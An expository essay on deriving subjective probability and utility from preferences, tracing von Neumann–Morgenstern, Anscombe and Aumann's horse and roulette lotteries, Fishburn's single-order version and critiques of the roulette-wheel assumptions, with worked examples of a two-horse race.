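# Deriving subjective probability and utility from Anscombe–Aumann horse lotteries or from bets on one's own anticipations

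## Acts, preferences and the problem of measuring belief

Subjective expected utility is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It holds that a person assigns a probability to each way an uncertain matter may turn out and a number, called its utility, to each thing that may then happen to them. The person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. An observer can see which options a person picks over others but not the probabilities or utilities, so much work in decision theory since the 1920s has gone into finding out when choices are enough to recover both.

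In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a short way to derive subjective probability and utility from preferences. They combined a horse race, which has no given probabilities, with a roulette wheel, whose probabilities are known. Other theorists have tried to do without the wheel. Gianluca Cassese did so in a 2024 paper by treating a choice as a bet on whether the outcome will meet one's own anticipation. The two approaches share a few concepts.

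### States, consequences and acts

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A state is one complete way the uncertain matter may turn out, and an event is a set of states. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) counted "anything that may happen to the person" as a consequence, including health and the approval of friends as well as money. People choose between acts, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

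Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is an act whose consequence is a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first is another act, which leaves a saucer to wash in either state. A cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet has four states to consider instead of two, because each state must also specify whether it does.

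In Savage's theory, a person ranks every function from states to consequences, including some acts that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Such constant acts are still useful because they put sure consequences into the same ranking as gambles.

A race between two horses, One and Two, is about the smallest case that shows everything at work. Assume that there are no dead heats, so there are two states. Write E for the event that One wins. The prizes are sums of money from £0 to £100 in whole pence. Suppose a certain person gives E a probability of 0.6, and that for this person the utility of £x is u(x) = √x/10. Then £0 has utility 0, £100 has utility 1, and £25 already has utility 0.5. The act "£25 if One wins, £9 if Two wins" has expected utility

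0.6 × u(25) + 0.4 × u(9) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42.

| Act | If One wins | If Two wins | Expected utility | Equally good sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bet above | £25 | £9 | 0.42 | £17.64 |
| The same prizes, swapped | £9 | £25 | 0.38 | £14.44 |
| A constant act | £16 | £16 | 0.40 | £16.00 |

So the person chooses the first bet over a sure £16, and a sure £16 over the second bet. By the person's own probabilities, the first bet pays £18.60 on average, yet they would swap it for a sure £17.64, because with square-root utility each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. All this is easy to calculate from the 0.6 and the square root, but an observer who sees only the choices must infer the probability and the utility function from them.

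### Preference and numbers

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, took preference as an undefined primitive and supposed that people can identify at least some of their preferences by questioning themselves. Savage objected to introspection as a test and wanted preferences to show up in decisions, at least in principle. On his account, preferring f to g roughly means choosing f when f and g are the only acts available. Indifference is harder to detect this way, since someone who has to choose will pick one act even if indifferent. Savage suggested adding a tiny bonus to one act and seeing whether the person then chooses it, though he conceded that this test is slightly circular, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

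Nearly every theory in this field starts with two conditions on preference, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A person who would swap A for B and B for C, and would then pay to swap C for A, ends up where they began with less money. Completeness is more doubtful. Many philosophers hold that a rational person may have no view on how two very different options compare.

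A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when a given formula describes them. In the simplest one, preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive exactly when the options can be numbered so that a preferred option always has a higher number. These numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order counts, so they are useless for averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4 and the other between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if 5 is the highest number, replacing it with 10 preserves the order of the options and changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better. Averaging utilities therefore requires numbers whose differences are also meaningful.

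### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained such numbers by having people rank lotteries as well as prizes. A lottery is a list of prizes with chances that add up to one, and the chances are given, as with a fair roulette wheel. Two lotteries p and q can be mixed with a weight α, so that each prize x has the chance αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x). This is like spinning the wheel once to decide which lottery to play, then playing it.

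In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) checks the theorem with the proof assistant Lean 4 and groups the axioms under order, continuity and independence. Order means completeness and transitivity, now for lotteries. Continuity means that if p is better than r and q lies between them, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse. Independence means that if p is better than q, then p mixed with any third lottery r is better than q mixed with r in the same proportion, and if p and q are equally good, so are the two mixtures. The theorem is that, for a finite set of prizes, preferences among lotteries satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the person always favours the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x).

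The proof also gives a way to measure u. Since there are finitely many prizes, there is a best one and a worst one, here £100 and £0. A lottery between these two gets better as the chance of £100 rises, and by continuity it does so without jumps. So for each prize, exactly one chance of £100 makes the lottery as good as having the prize for certain. That chance is the prize's utility. The person in the example is indifferent between a sure £25 and a 50% chance of £100, so u(25) = 0.5, and between a sure £9 and a 30% chance of £100, so u(9) = 0.3.

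Independence then extends the scale to every other lottery. Suppose a lottery gives £25 or £9 with equal chances. By independence, replacing the £25 with its equivalent, a 50% chance of £100, and the £9 with a 30% chance of £100 leaves the lottery just as good. The overall chance of £100 is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. The same substitution reduces any lottery to a chance of the best prize, so lotteries can be compared by that chance. This also assumes that people care only about the overall chances, not how many spins of the wheel produce them.

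This argument depends mainly on independence, which is missing from von Neumann and Morgenstern's original list of axioms. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the confusion that followed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the condition in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had written their axioms for utilities, in effect for whole classes of equally good prospects. Mixing such classes makes sense only if equally good prospects can replace one another in a mixture, so their notation already assumed independence for indifferent lotteries.

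It is also the axiom that people most famously break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the economist Maurice Allais's example that uses lotteries with 100 tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400, with nothing on the remaining tickets in either case. If u(0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.34u(2400) is greater than 0.33u(2500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

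How much this matters depends on what the axioms are for. Savage distinguished an empirical interpretation, in which they predict what people do, from a normative one, in which they work like logic and help people find inconsistencies in their own decisions. He thought the empirical theory "crude and shallow" and cared chiefly about the normative one. Allais's example is a problem for measurement under either interpretation, because no utility function of this kind can represent preferences that break the axioms.

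Some people also doubt continuity. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, but the same people will risk crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

The function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. If u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Replacing u with 4u + 1 changes the value of the bet of £25 on One and £9 on Two from 0.42 to 2.68, but every comparison between bets stays the same. Ratios of utility differences also stay the same, so on either scale the difference in utility between £9 and £25 is a fifth of the difference between £0 and £100. The uniqueness of u does not make one person's utility comparable with another's.

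### How a bet mixes belief with value

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only options whose chances are given. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has only weather records and some opinion about how far to trust them, and a bettor at a racecourse is in a similar position. These cases call for a representation theorem that yields both probabilities and utilities, ideally with a unique probability function.

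Choices do show something about belief. The person in the example prefers the first bet in the table to the second, and the two differ only in which horse carries the larger prize. Anyone who prefers £25 to £9 and makes that choice presumably thinks One is more likely to win. This inference can fail, since a bettor may back a horse just because they like its name, an example from an essay on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website. When the inference holds, it gives only an order of likelihood, not a number such as 0.6.

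To get a number one might look for the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as a bet. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, gives the formula. Suppose the person is indifferent between m for certain and a bet that pays b if E happens and w if it does not. If they maximise expected utility, then

p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

The right-hand side is a ratio of differences, so it does not depend on the zero and unit chosen for u. Probability can therefore be unique even though utility is not, provided that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever horse wins.

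The formula gives p(E) only if u is already known. The person in the example would swap "£100 if One wins, otherwise nothing" for £36, and since u(36) = 0.6, the formula gives p(E) = 0.6. An observer who sees only the £36 and assumes that the person's utility is proportional to money will conclude that p(E) = 0.36. An observer who knew p(E) could instead use the formula to find u(36), but one who knows neither p(E) nor u(36) has one equation with two unknowns.

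The person would also swap a second bet, "£100 if Two wins, otherwise nothing", for £16. That rules out the proportional valuation, on which a bettor who gave One a probability of 0.36 would want £64. But the second bet adds another unknown, the utility of £16, so the two choices still don't settle the probability of One. Someone with a probability of 0.7 for One, a utility of 0.7 for £36 and a utility of 0.3 for £16 would make both choices as well.

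Attitude to risk can also affect the prices people accept for bets. Neth describes a bettor, Bob, who values money in proportion to its amount and believes a coin is fair, but will pay no more than 10 cents for a bet of one dollar on heads. The formula gives Bob's belief in heads as 0.1, which is wrong. Bob follows a rival theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, risk-weighted expected utility, in which a good prize may get less weight than its probability. A bettor like this who gave One a probability of 0.6, valued money proportionally and squared every probability would accept exactly £36 and £16 for the two bets on the horses. Lotteries with known chances would reveal the difference, since this bettor would accept £13 in place of equal chances of £25 and £9, while the person in the example would want £16.

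Theorists have often assumed either probability or utility and derived the other. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe von Neumann and Morgenstern as assuming probability and deriving utility, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti as assuming the utility of money and deriving probability, and Savage as deriving both. This grouping is a little unfair to Ramsey, who, as Neth notes, also sketched a way to measure utility.

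Measuring both probability and utility requires a scale that depends neither on how likely the person thinks a horse is to win nor on how much they value the prize. Anscombe and Aumann use known chances as this scale. Someone who finds "£100 if One wins" exactly as good as a 60% chance of £100 on a roulette wheel gives One a probability of 0.6, however much they value £100, because the prize is the same in both bets. Ramsey and Savage built the scale from the person's preferences among acts, without assuming known chances. De Finetti used the price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet, and Cassese uses stakes that the person places on acts rather than on horses.

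## How Anscombe and Aumann use a roulette wheel

Anscombe and Aumann published their method in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), which begins by distinguishing two senses of "probability". One is close to plausibility, and a bettor's opinion of a horse is a probability in this sense. The other is a physical quantity that anyone can estimate by counting successes in a run of trials, as with a roulette wheel. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used physical chances to define utility. According to *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023), the new idea in the 1963 paper was to use the same chances to measure a person's subjective probabilities.

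Sarin and Wakker (1997), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, list several other derivations that use a randomising device, the earliest by Herman Rubin in 1949. They attribute the popularity of Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 version to its transparent axioms and simple proofs.

### Roulette lotteries and horse lotteries

A roulette lottery pays ordinary prizes with chances that everyone knows and agrees on, so it is the same as a lottery in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In a horse lottery, the winning horse determines which roulette lottery the bettor plays, and the horses' chances of winning are not given. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* compares a horse lottery to a race that pays its winners in vouchers for a roulette bet instead of cash.

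In the race between One and Two, [R, Q] denotes the horse lottery that pays the roulette lottery R if One wins and Q if Two wins. A sure sum counts as a roulette lottery with a single prize, so the bet "£25 if One wins, £9 if Two wins" is the horse lottery [£25, £9]. If R and Q are the same, the horse lottery amounts to the roulette lottery R, whichever horse wins.

The 1963 note also has a third layer, in which the prizes of a roulette lottery are horse lotteries. Later versions drop this layer. The wheel spins before the race to determine which betting slip the person holds, and after the race the slip may entitle them to another spin. The extra layer lets the person rank, for example, a 30% chance of a bet on One against a 50% chance of a bet on Two, and the proof depends on such comparisons.

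### What the 1963 construction assumes

A person in this theory has two preference orders, one over roulette lotteries with ordinary prizes and one over roulette lotteries with horse lotteries as prizes. Anscombe and Aumann assume that both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the expected utility theorem applies to each. It gives a utility function u for prizes and roulette lotteries from the first order, and a function V (Anscombe and Aumann's u*) for horse lotteries from the second. A roulette lottery that gives the horse lottery f with chance α and g otherwise has the value αV(f) + (1 − α)V(g).

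So far V only assigns a number to each horse lottery. Two more assumptions connect V to u and determine how V([R, Q]) depends on R and Q.

Monotonicity means that improving the prize in one state never makes a horse lottery worse. If R is at least as good as R′, then [R, Q] is at least as good as [R′, Q]. So replacing R with an equally good roulette lottery inside a horse lottery doesn't change V. The lecture notes *Subjective Probability* also require that if R is better than R′, then [R, R], which gives R whichever horse wins, is better than [R′, R′]. This ensures that V depends on the prizes.

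Reversal of order means that the person does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Suppose a wheel gives even chances of two tickets, "£100 if One wins" and "£100 if Two wins". Whichever horse wins, the person has an even chance of holding the right ticket. Reversal of order makes this wheel exactly as good as a horse lottery that pays an even chance of £100 whichever horse wins, which is just an even chance of £100. Some people object because they know before the race which horse they need if the wheel spins first, but not if it spins afterwards.

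### The definition of a subjective probability

Both u and V have an arbitrary zero and unit, so we may set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, and likewise V([£0, £0]) = 0 and V([£100, £100]) = 1. Anscombe and Aumann then define the subjective probability of a state as the value of the act that pays the best prize in that state and the worst prize in every other. For the two horses,

p₁ = V([£100, £0]) and p₂ = V([£0, £100]).

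This definition has a direct meaning in choices. V is an expected utility function for spins that come before the race, so an act with value 0.6 is as good as a 60% chance of [£100, £100]. A person has a probability of 0.6 for One if they would swap the ticket "£100 if One wins" for a 60% chance of £100, in either direction. JonahS (2014), in the reading notes *"A Definition of Subjective Probability" by Anscombe and Aumann*, describes the probability as a threshold, the greatest lower bound of the roulette chances that the person would prefer to the ticket. Someone with a probability of 0.6 would prefer a 61% chance of £100 to the ticket, and the ticket to a 59% chance.

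Only one chance of £100 can match each ticket, because a higher chance is always better than a lower one. The two probabilities also add up to one. A wheel that gives even chances of the two tickets has the value 0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂. By reversal of order, it is as good as an even chance of £100, which has the value 0.5, so p₁ + p₂ = 1. With n horses, the same argument works with a wheel that gives each ticket a chance of 1/n.

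None of this shows that the person uses these numbers to evaluate other bets. Someone might match One to 60% on the wheel and still rank bets such as [£25, £9] by some quite different rule. The theorem rules that out. For any horse lottery,

V([R₁, …, Rₙ]) = p₁u(R₁) + … + pₙu(Rₙ).

### The proof

The act [£25, £9] pays £25 if One wins and £9 if Two wins. The person in the example is indifferent between £25 and a 50% chance of £100, and between £9 and a 30% chance of £100. By monotonicity, replacing each prize with its equivalent doesn't change the act's value to them. The result is a horse lottery that gives a 50% chance of £100 if One wins and a 30% chance if Two wins.

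The next step moves the wheel in front of the race. We need a wheel that hands out tickets on the horses in such a way that the chance of £100 is 50% if One wins and 30% if Two wins. This one does it:

| The wheel gives | Chance | If One wins | If Two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket on One | 50% | £100 | £0 |
| A ticket on Two | 30% | £0 | £100 |
| A blank | 20% | £0 | £0 |
| Overall chance of £100 | | 50% | 30% |

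By reversal of order, this wheel is as good as the horse lottery. The wheel is a roulette lottery over horse lotteries, so its value under V is the expected value of its prizes. Tickets on One and Two have values 0.6 and 0.4 by definition, and a blank has value 0, so the wheel's value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42. This is the value calculated in the first section from the person's probabilities and utilities, but here the calculation uses only V, the definition of the probabilities and the two linking assumptions.

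After the reversal, the 50% and 30% that started out as utilities are chances of holding one ticket or another. JonahS calls this the most subtle step and the core of the theorem. It is subtle because the 50% changes from a measure of how much the person values £25 into a physical probability that multiplies the value of a ticket. Expected utility over the wheel permits that multiplication.

The wheel can hand out tickets on One and Two with chances of 50% and 30% because these total less than 100%. For the act [£64, £36], the equivalent chances of £100 are 80% and 60%, which total more than 100%, so no wheel can hand out tickets with those chances. We therefore dilute the act first, using a wheel that gives an even chance of [£64, £36] and otherwise a blank. This gamble is worth half of V([£64, £36]). By reversal of order, it is as good as a horse lottery that pays a 40% chance of £100 if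 One wins and a 30% chance if Two wins. These chances total 70%, so the earlier argument applies and gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36. The undiluted act is therefore worth 0.72, which equals 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6.

In general, let the lotteries R₁, …, Rₙ have utilities that add up to c. When c is more than one, playing the act with a chance of 1/c gives

V([R₁, …, Rₙ])/c = p₁u(R₁)/c + … + pₙu(Rₙ)/c,

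and multiplying by c gives the theorem. Any dilution that brings the total down to 100% or less will do equally well, as the even chance did above. JonahS follows the case where c is less than one and scales the chances up until they total exactly 100%, which removes the need for a blank in the table.

The result does not depend on using £100 and £0 as the fixed prizes. An experimenter could instead use £25 and £9, setting the value of [£9, £9] to zero and that of [£25, £25] to one. On the old scale these constant acts are worth 0.3 and 0.5, and [£25, £9] is worth 0.42. On the new scale [£25, £9] is worth (0.42 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6, so One still has a probability of 0.6.

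The wheel also distinguishes the person in the example from someone who accepts the same sure sums of money but has a probability of 0.7 for One. The person in the example would match the ticket on One to a 60% chance of £100, and the other would match it to a 70% chance, whatever £36 is worth to either of them.

### Fishburn's version

Hardly anyone now uses the theory in its 1963 form. Bastianello and Vergopoulos trace the standard version to chapter 13 of Fishburn's 1970 book, which uses only one preference order. Acts are still functions from states to roulette lotteries, but no wheel is spun before the race. Instead, Fishburn mixes two acts state by state. For acts f and g and a weight α, the objective mixture αf + (1 − α)g pays the roulette lottery αf(s) + (1 − α)g(s) in each state s.

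For example, an equal mixture of [£25, £9] and [£9, £25] gives even chances of £25 and £9 whether One or Two wins, although the payoff of each act alone depends on the race. The mixture's value is 0.4, halfway between the acts' values of 0.42 and 0.38, and it is as good as a sure £16.

The first three of the five axioms are order, continuity and independence from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, applied to acts instead of lotteries. Independence now requires that f is at least as good as g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h is at least as good as αg + (1 − α)h, for any act h and any α above zero. The fourth, monotonicity, is that f is at least as good as g whenever f(s) is at least as good as g(s) in every state s. The fifth, non-triviality, is that the person strictly prefers some act to another.

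Monotonicity compares roulette lotteries, although the preference order covers acts. It does this by treating each roulette lottery as the constant act that pays it whatever happens. The theorem is that, with finitely many states, preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when there are a probability P for each state and a utility function u, not constant, such that the person ranks acts by

V(f) = Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

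where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the roulette lottery f(s). P is unique, and u is unique except for its zero and unit.

Order, continuity and independence yield a function V that averages over mixtures, so that the value of αf + (1 − α)g is αV(f) + (1 − α)V(g). A small piece of algebra then splits V into one part for each state. Take the equal mixture of [£25, £0] and [£0, £9]. It pays an even chance of £25 if One wins and an even chance of £9 if Two wins, with nothing otherwise. The equal mixture of [£25, £9] and [£0, £0] pays exactly the same, so the two mixtures are one act. Since V averages over both,

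V([£25, £0]) + V([£0, £9]) = V([£25, £9]) + V([£0, £0]).

Since V([£0, £0]) = 0, the value of [£25, £9] is the sum of the values of [£25, £0] and [£0, £9], which is 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.42. For n states, the proofs in Fishburn and on the HET Website use the same method with an equal mixture of n acts, each differing from a fixed reference act in only one state.

At this stage the person has a separate utility function for each state, and the value of an act is the sum over states. There are no probabilities yet. The number 0.3 might come from a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 0.5, or from a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 1, if £25 were worth twice as much to the person when One wins.

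Monotonicity removes this freedom by making the person rank roulette lotteries the same way in every state that matters to them. Lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), state this as an axiom called state-independence. Two expected utility functions that rank all roulette lotteries alike can differ only in zero and unit, so the utility function for state s must be b(s)u plus a constant, with the same u throughout. The probability of s is b(s) divided by the sum of all the b's. If V is scaled so that [£100, £100] has the value 5, then [£100, £0] has the value 3 and [£0, £100] has the value 2, so the probabilities of the two states are 3/5 and 2/5.

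Non-triviality ensures that at least one b is above zero, which the division requires. If someone were indifferent between all acts, every assignment of probabilities would fit their preferences equally well. If a state's b is zero, the prizes in that state never affect the person's choices. Decision theorists call such a state null and give it a probability of zero.

The Pittsburgh slides outline another proof, which represents each act by a list of its utilities, one for each state, so that [£25, £9] becomes the point (0.5, 0.3) in a square. This loses no relevant information, because monotonicity makes acts with the same utilities in every state equally good. Independence and continuity imply that the sets of equally good points are parallel straight lines. For the person in the example, the line through (0.5, 0.3) contains the points (a, b) with 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.42, and it crosses the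 diagonal at (0.42, 0.42), which is a sure £17.64. The slope of the lines gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Like the 1963 proof, this one uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem twice, first to find the utilities and then to find the probabilities.

Reversal of order is no longer a listed axiom, but the definition of a mixture still assumes it. Independence is most persuasive when the wheel spins before the race. Suppose one wheel would give me either f or h, and another would give me either g or h with the same chances. Since h is common to both, I should prefer the first wheel exactly when I prefer f to g. In Fishburn's mixtures, though, the wheel spins after the race, so applying this argument to them assumes that the order makes no difference. According to *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* (2024), fixing the order is harmless under subjective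 expected utility, but it excludes some plausible behaviour by people who dislike unknown chances.

Ferreira (1972), in *On Subjective Probability and Expected Utilities*, thought the single preference order more elegant but saw an advantage in the original pair, because it shows how the subjective probabilities arise. That seems right, since in the 1963 proof the probability of One is the value of a ticket from the start, whereas in Fishburn's it appears only at the end, as a ratio of scale factors. The single order was very convenient for later theorists because it left only one kind of object to have preferences about.

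### How many states the theory needs

Anscombe and Aumann's theory applies even to a race with two horses. Such a race is too small for Savage's theory, in which no single state can have positive probability and anyone must be able to divide the states into any number of equally likely events. The roulette wheel provides the fine gradations of probability that Savage has to find among the states, so Anscombe and Aumann can allow a small number of states with very unequal probabilities.

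The theory does not need every prize to be possible in every state either, as long as the number of states is finite. Fishburn proves a version in which only two prizes, one better than the other, must be available in every state. They serve as the £100 and the £0. The other prizes can differ from state to state, provided that the person ranks any lotteries available in two relevant states the same way in both.

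For infinitely many states, Fishburn makes all prizes available in every state and adds a dominance axiom. If every lottery that an act might pay is worse than some fixed roulette lottery, the act is no better than that lottery, and the same holds with "better" and "worse" swapped. The resulting probabilities can take almost any form, but utility must be bounded if the states divide into an endless series of events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility had no upper limit, an act could pay prizes of utility 2, 4, 8 and so on in these events. Each event would add 1 to the expected utility, making it infinite, but V takes only finite values. A parallel argument shows that utility has a lower limit.

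Ferreira also extended the original construction, with its two preference orders, to infinitely many states. With a further continuity condition, Ferreira obtained countable additivity, meaning that the probability that some event in an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

### Measuring probabilities by matching

An interviewer can apply this definition directly by fixing a good prize and a bad one, offering a person a ticket on an event, and varying the wheel's chance of the good prize until the person is indifferent between the ticket and the wheel. Sarin and Wakker describe this as the standard way to calibrate a subjective probability. The answers can be checked against each other, because someone who matches one horse to a chance p and another to a chance q should match a ticket that pays if either wins to p + q. In a two-horse race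 that ticket is a sure £100, so the two answers must add up to 100%. Someone who distrusts unknown chances might match horse One to 50% and horse Two to only 30%. By expected utility, an even chance of one ticket or the other would then be worth 0.4, but by reversal of order it is worth 0.5. The axioms therefore rule out these answers, whatever the person's reasons.

A person's attitude to risk distorts this measurement less than it distorts prices in money. Recall the bettor who gives One a probability of 0.6 but squares every probability, so that their price for the ticket suggests 0.36. They would also square the 60% on a roulette wheel, so they would match the ticket to a 60% chance of £100, which gives the right probability. The theorem still does not apply to them, because squaring probabilities violates independence. An interviewer could trust the 0.6 as a measure of belief, but would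 go wrong if they used it with expected utility to predict the bettor's other choices.

The axioms cover far more acts than an interviewer needs. In Sarin and Wakker's example, a bettor can only stake $1 on the first of three horses, stake $1 on the second, or stay out. The first horse pays $10 and the second pays $2, so the possible net results are $9, $1, $0 and −$1. Anscombe and Aumann's theory ranks every assignment of these four results to the three horses. Sarin and Wakker count 81 assignments, but there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, since each horse can be assigned any of four results. Many could never happen, such as winning $9 whichever horse comes first. The theory also ranks the infinitely many ways to assign roulette lotteries over the four results to the horses.

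To measure the probabilities, an interviewer needs only three tickets, each paying $1 if a given horse wins and −$1 otherwise. One of these is the real bet on the second horse. Three more, each paying $1 unless a given horse wins, are enough to check that the probabilities add up. Sarin and Wakker build on this with an axiom system that does not require all assignments of prizes to horses. It keeps the wheel but has no roulette lotteries inside the acts. They assume that an act is as good as the roulette lottery with matching chances, rather than deriving its value by reversal of order. On their account, [£25, £9] is as good as a 60% chance of £25 and a 40% chance of £9 because One matches 60% and Two matches 40%. This comes close to assuming the result, as they partly concede by offering a second set of axioms for readers who find the first too near to the formula. But it requires no assumption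 about whether people care when the wheel spins.

Deriving only the probabilities requires even less. Bastianello and Vergopoulos combine the race and the wheel into a single state, such as "One wins and the ball lands on 17", and consider only bets between two fixed prizes. They assume the person ranks bets on the wheel by their chances of winning, and they add two axioms. Under the dominance axiom, two bets that are equally good given each possible winner of the race are equally good overall.

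Their independence axiom concerns bets with an extra condition. Suppose a ticket on One is as good as a ticket on a 60% stretch of the wheel, and let H be another result of the wheel that is statistically independent of that stretch, like the outcome of a separate spin. The two tickets remain equally good if both pay only when H also happens, and even if both also pay in some of the cases where H does not happen. These conditions are enough to define a subjective probability for the race. They hope experimenters will find this simple setting useful, since it requires no measurement of utility.

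### Changing one axiom at a time

Theories that reject subjective expected utility have long used the version with a single preference order. Objective mixtures let a theorist weaken independence, keep the other axioms, and work out what formula follows. David Schmeidler did this in 1989 by applying independence only when each of the two acts being compared rises and falls across the states together with the act mixed into both. For instance, [£25, £9] and [£16, £4] both do better when One wins, so neither can offset the other's risk, but an equal mixture of [£25, £9] and [£9, £25] gives the same lottery whichever horse wins. Under Schmeidler's weaker axiom, a person may prefer a mixture to either of the acts in it, and the weights on events in the resulting formula need not add up like probabilities.

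## What the roulette wheel takes for granted

Schmeidler gave up full independence but kept the roulette wheel, and most later theorists have done the same. Using the wheel requires several assumptions. Monotonicity is on Fishburn's list of axioms, but the others are part of the definition of an act or a mixture, so a reader who checks only the axioms will miss them.

### Chances that everyone accepts

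Anscombe and Aumann define personal probability using chances that are not personal. Someone who thinks every probability is an opinion will say that the wheel's 60% is also an opinion, though a widely shared one. Ghirardato and Pennesi (2018), in *A general theory of subjective mixtures*, see a conceptual problem with relying on the wheel, because everyone involved has to agree on its mixtures.

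The usual reply is that the wheel is a measuring instrument, which Bastianello and Vergopoulos compare to a yardstick and a thermometer. To measure one person's probabilities, we only need that person to rank bets on the wheel by their chances of winning. They can do so whether they regard a 60% chance as a physical fact or as their own opinion about a well-made wheel. Other people's views of the wheel matter only when we compare one person's probabilities with another's. The objection is still partly right, because the theory takes the person's beliefs about the wheel as given and explains only their beliefs about the horses.

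People distort known chances, but matching an event to a chance on the wheel can still give the right probability. The bettor described earlier, who values money in proportion to its amount and squares every probability, still matches One to the right chance because the squaring applies equally to One and to the wheel.

The wheel gives the right probability for this bettor but the wrong utility, because measuring utility means comparing a gamble with a sure sum. When asked what chance of £100 is as good as a sure £25, the bettor says 50%, since 0.5 squared is 0.25. The interviewer writes down u(25) = 0.5, and further questions of this kind produce exactly the square-root utility function of the person in the first example, even though this bettor values £25 at a quarter of £100.

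The probability is also wrong if the bettor squares the wheel's chances but not their own probabilities for the horses. They would then match One to about 77% and Two to about 63%. These add up to about 141%, so the interviewer would know that something was wrong, but not what the bettor believed.

Such departures are common, and many are deliberate. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) tested several standard axioms for choices with known chances. For a given axiom, roughly 60% of participants behaved consistently with expected utility and 25% clearly violated the axiom. Nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. About half of the participants could be clearly classified, and 52% of these intentionally violated at least one axiom. An interviewer can correct mistaken violations by pointing them out, but not intentional ones.

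Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, try to make roulette lotteries a more reliable measuring tool. They argue that most departures from expected utility occur when the chances of the best and worst prizes vary. Trautmann and Wakker therefore hold those chances fixed. To find the sure sum that someone values as much as an even chance of £25 or £9, the interviewer offers two lotteries, each with a 20% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of £0. In one, the remaining 60% pays a sum m. In the other, it is split evenly between £25 and £9. The sure sum is the m that makes the two lotteries equally good to that person.

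Trautmann and Wakker then replace each roulette lottery inside a horse lottery with its sum m, so participants never see a two-stage bet. They use the answers to work out the preferences of an imaginary "twin", who has the participant's attitude to the horses but treats the wheel as Anscombe and Aumann assume. They admit that the extra prizes make the questions harder.

How well this repair works depends on which probabilities a person distorts. The bettor who squares probabilities would ordinarily accept £13 in place of even chances of £25 and £9. Holding the best and worst prizes fixed raises this to £14.60, but someone who valued money proportionally and obeyed expected utility would say £17. The repair closes less than half the gap because squaring distorts probabilities in the middle of the scale as well as near the ends.

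### Whether the order matters

Suppose half the wheel is red and half is black, and there are two betting slips. The colour slip pays £100 if the wheel shows red, whichever horse wins. The mixed slip becomes a ticket on One if the wheel shows red and a ticket on Two if it shows black.

| Winner | Colour slip, red | Colour slip, black | Mixed slip, red | Mixed slip, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | £100 | £0 | £100 | £0 |
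| Two | £100 | £0 | £0 | £100 |

Reading along the rows means supposing that the race is over and the wheel is still to spin. In either row, both slips give an even chance of £100. Reading down the columns means supposing that the wheel has already stopped. The colour slip is then worth either £100 or nothing, while the mixed slip is a ticket on one horse or the other. A person who distrusts the race might swap a ticket on either horse for a 40% chance of £100. Reading down the columns, they would value the mixed slip at a 40% chance of £100 and the colour slip at a 50% chance.

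Reversal of order rules out this preference. In the 1963 note, this reversal is a stated assumption, so a reader can reject it. In Fishburn's version, a horse lottery is a list with one roulette lottery for each horse. The two slips have the same list, so they are the same act, and the framework cannot express a preference between them. *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* reverses Fishburn's timing, so that the wheel spins first, to allow choices like this one.

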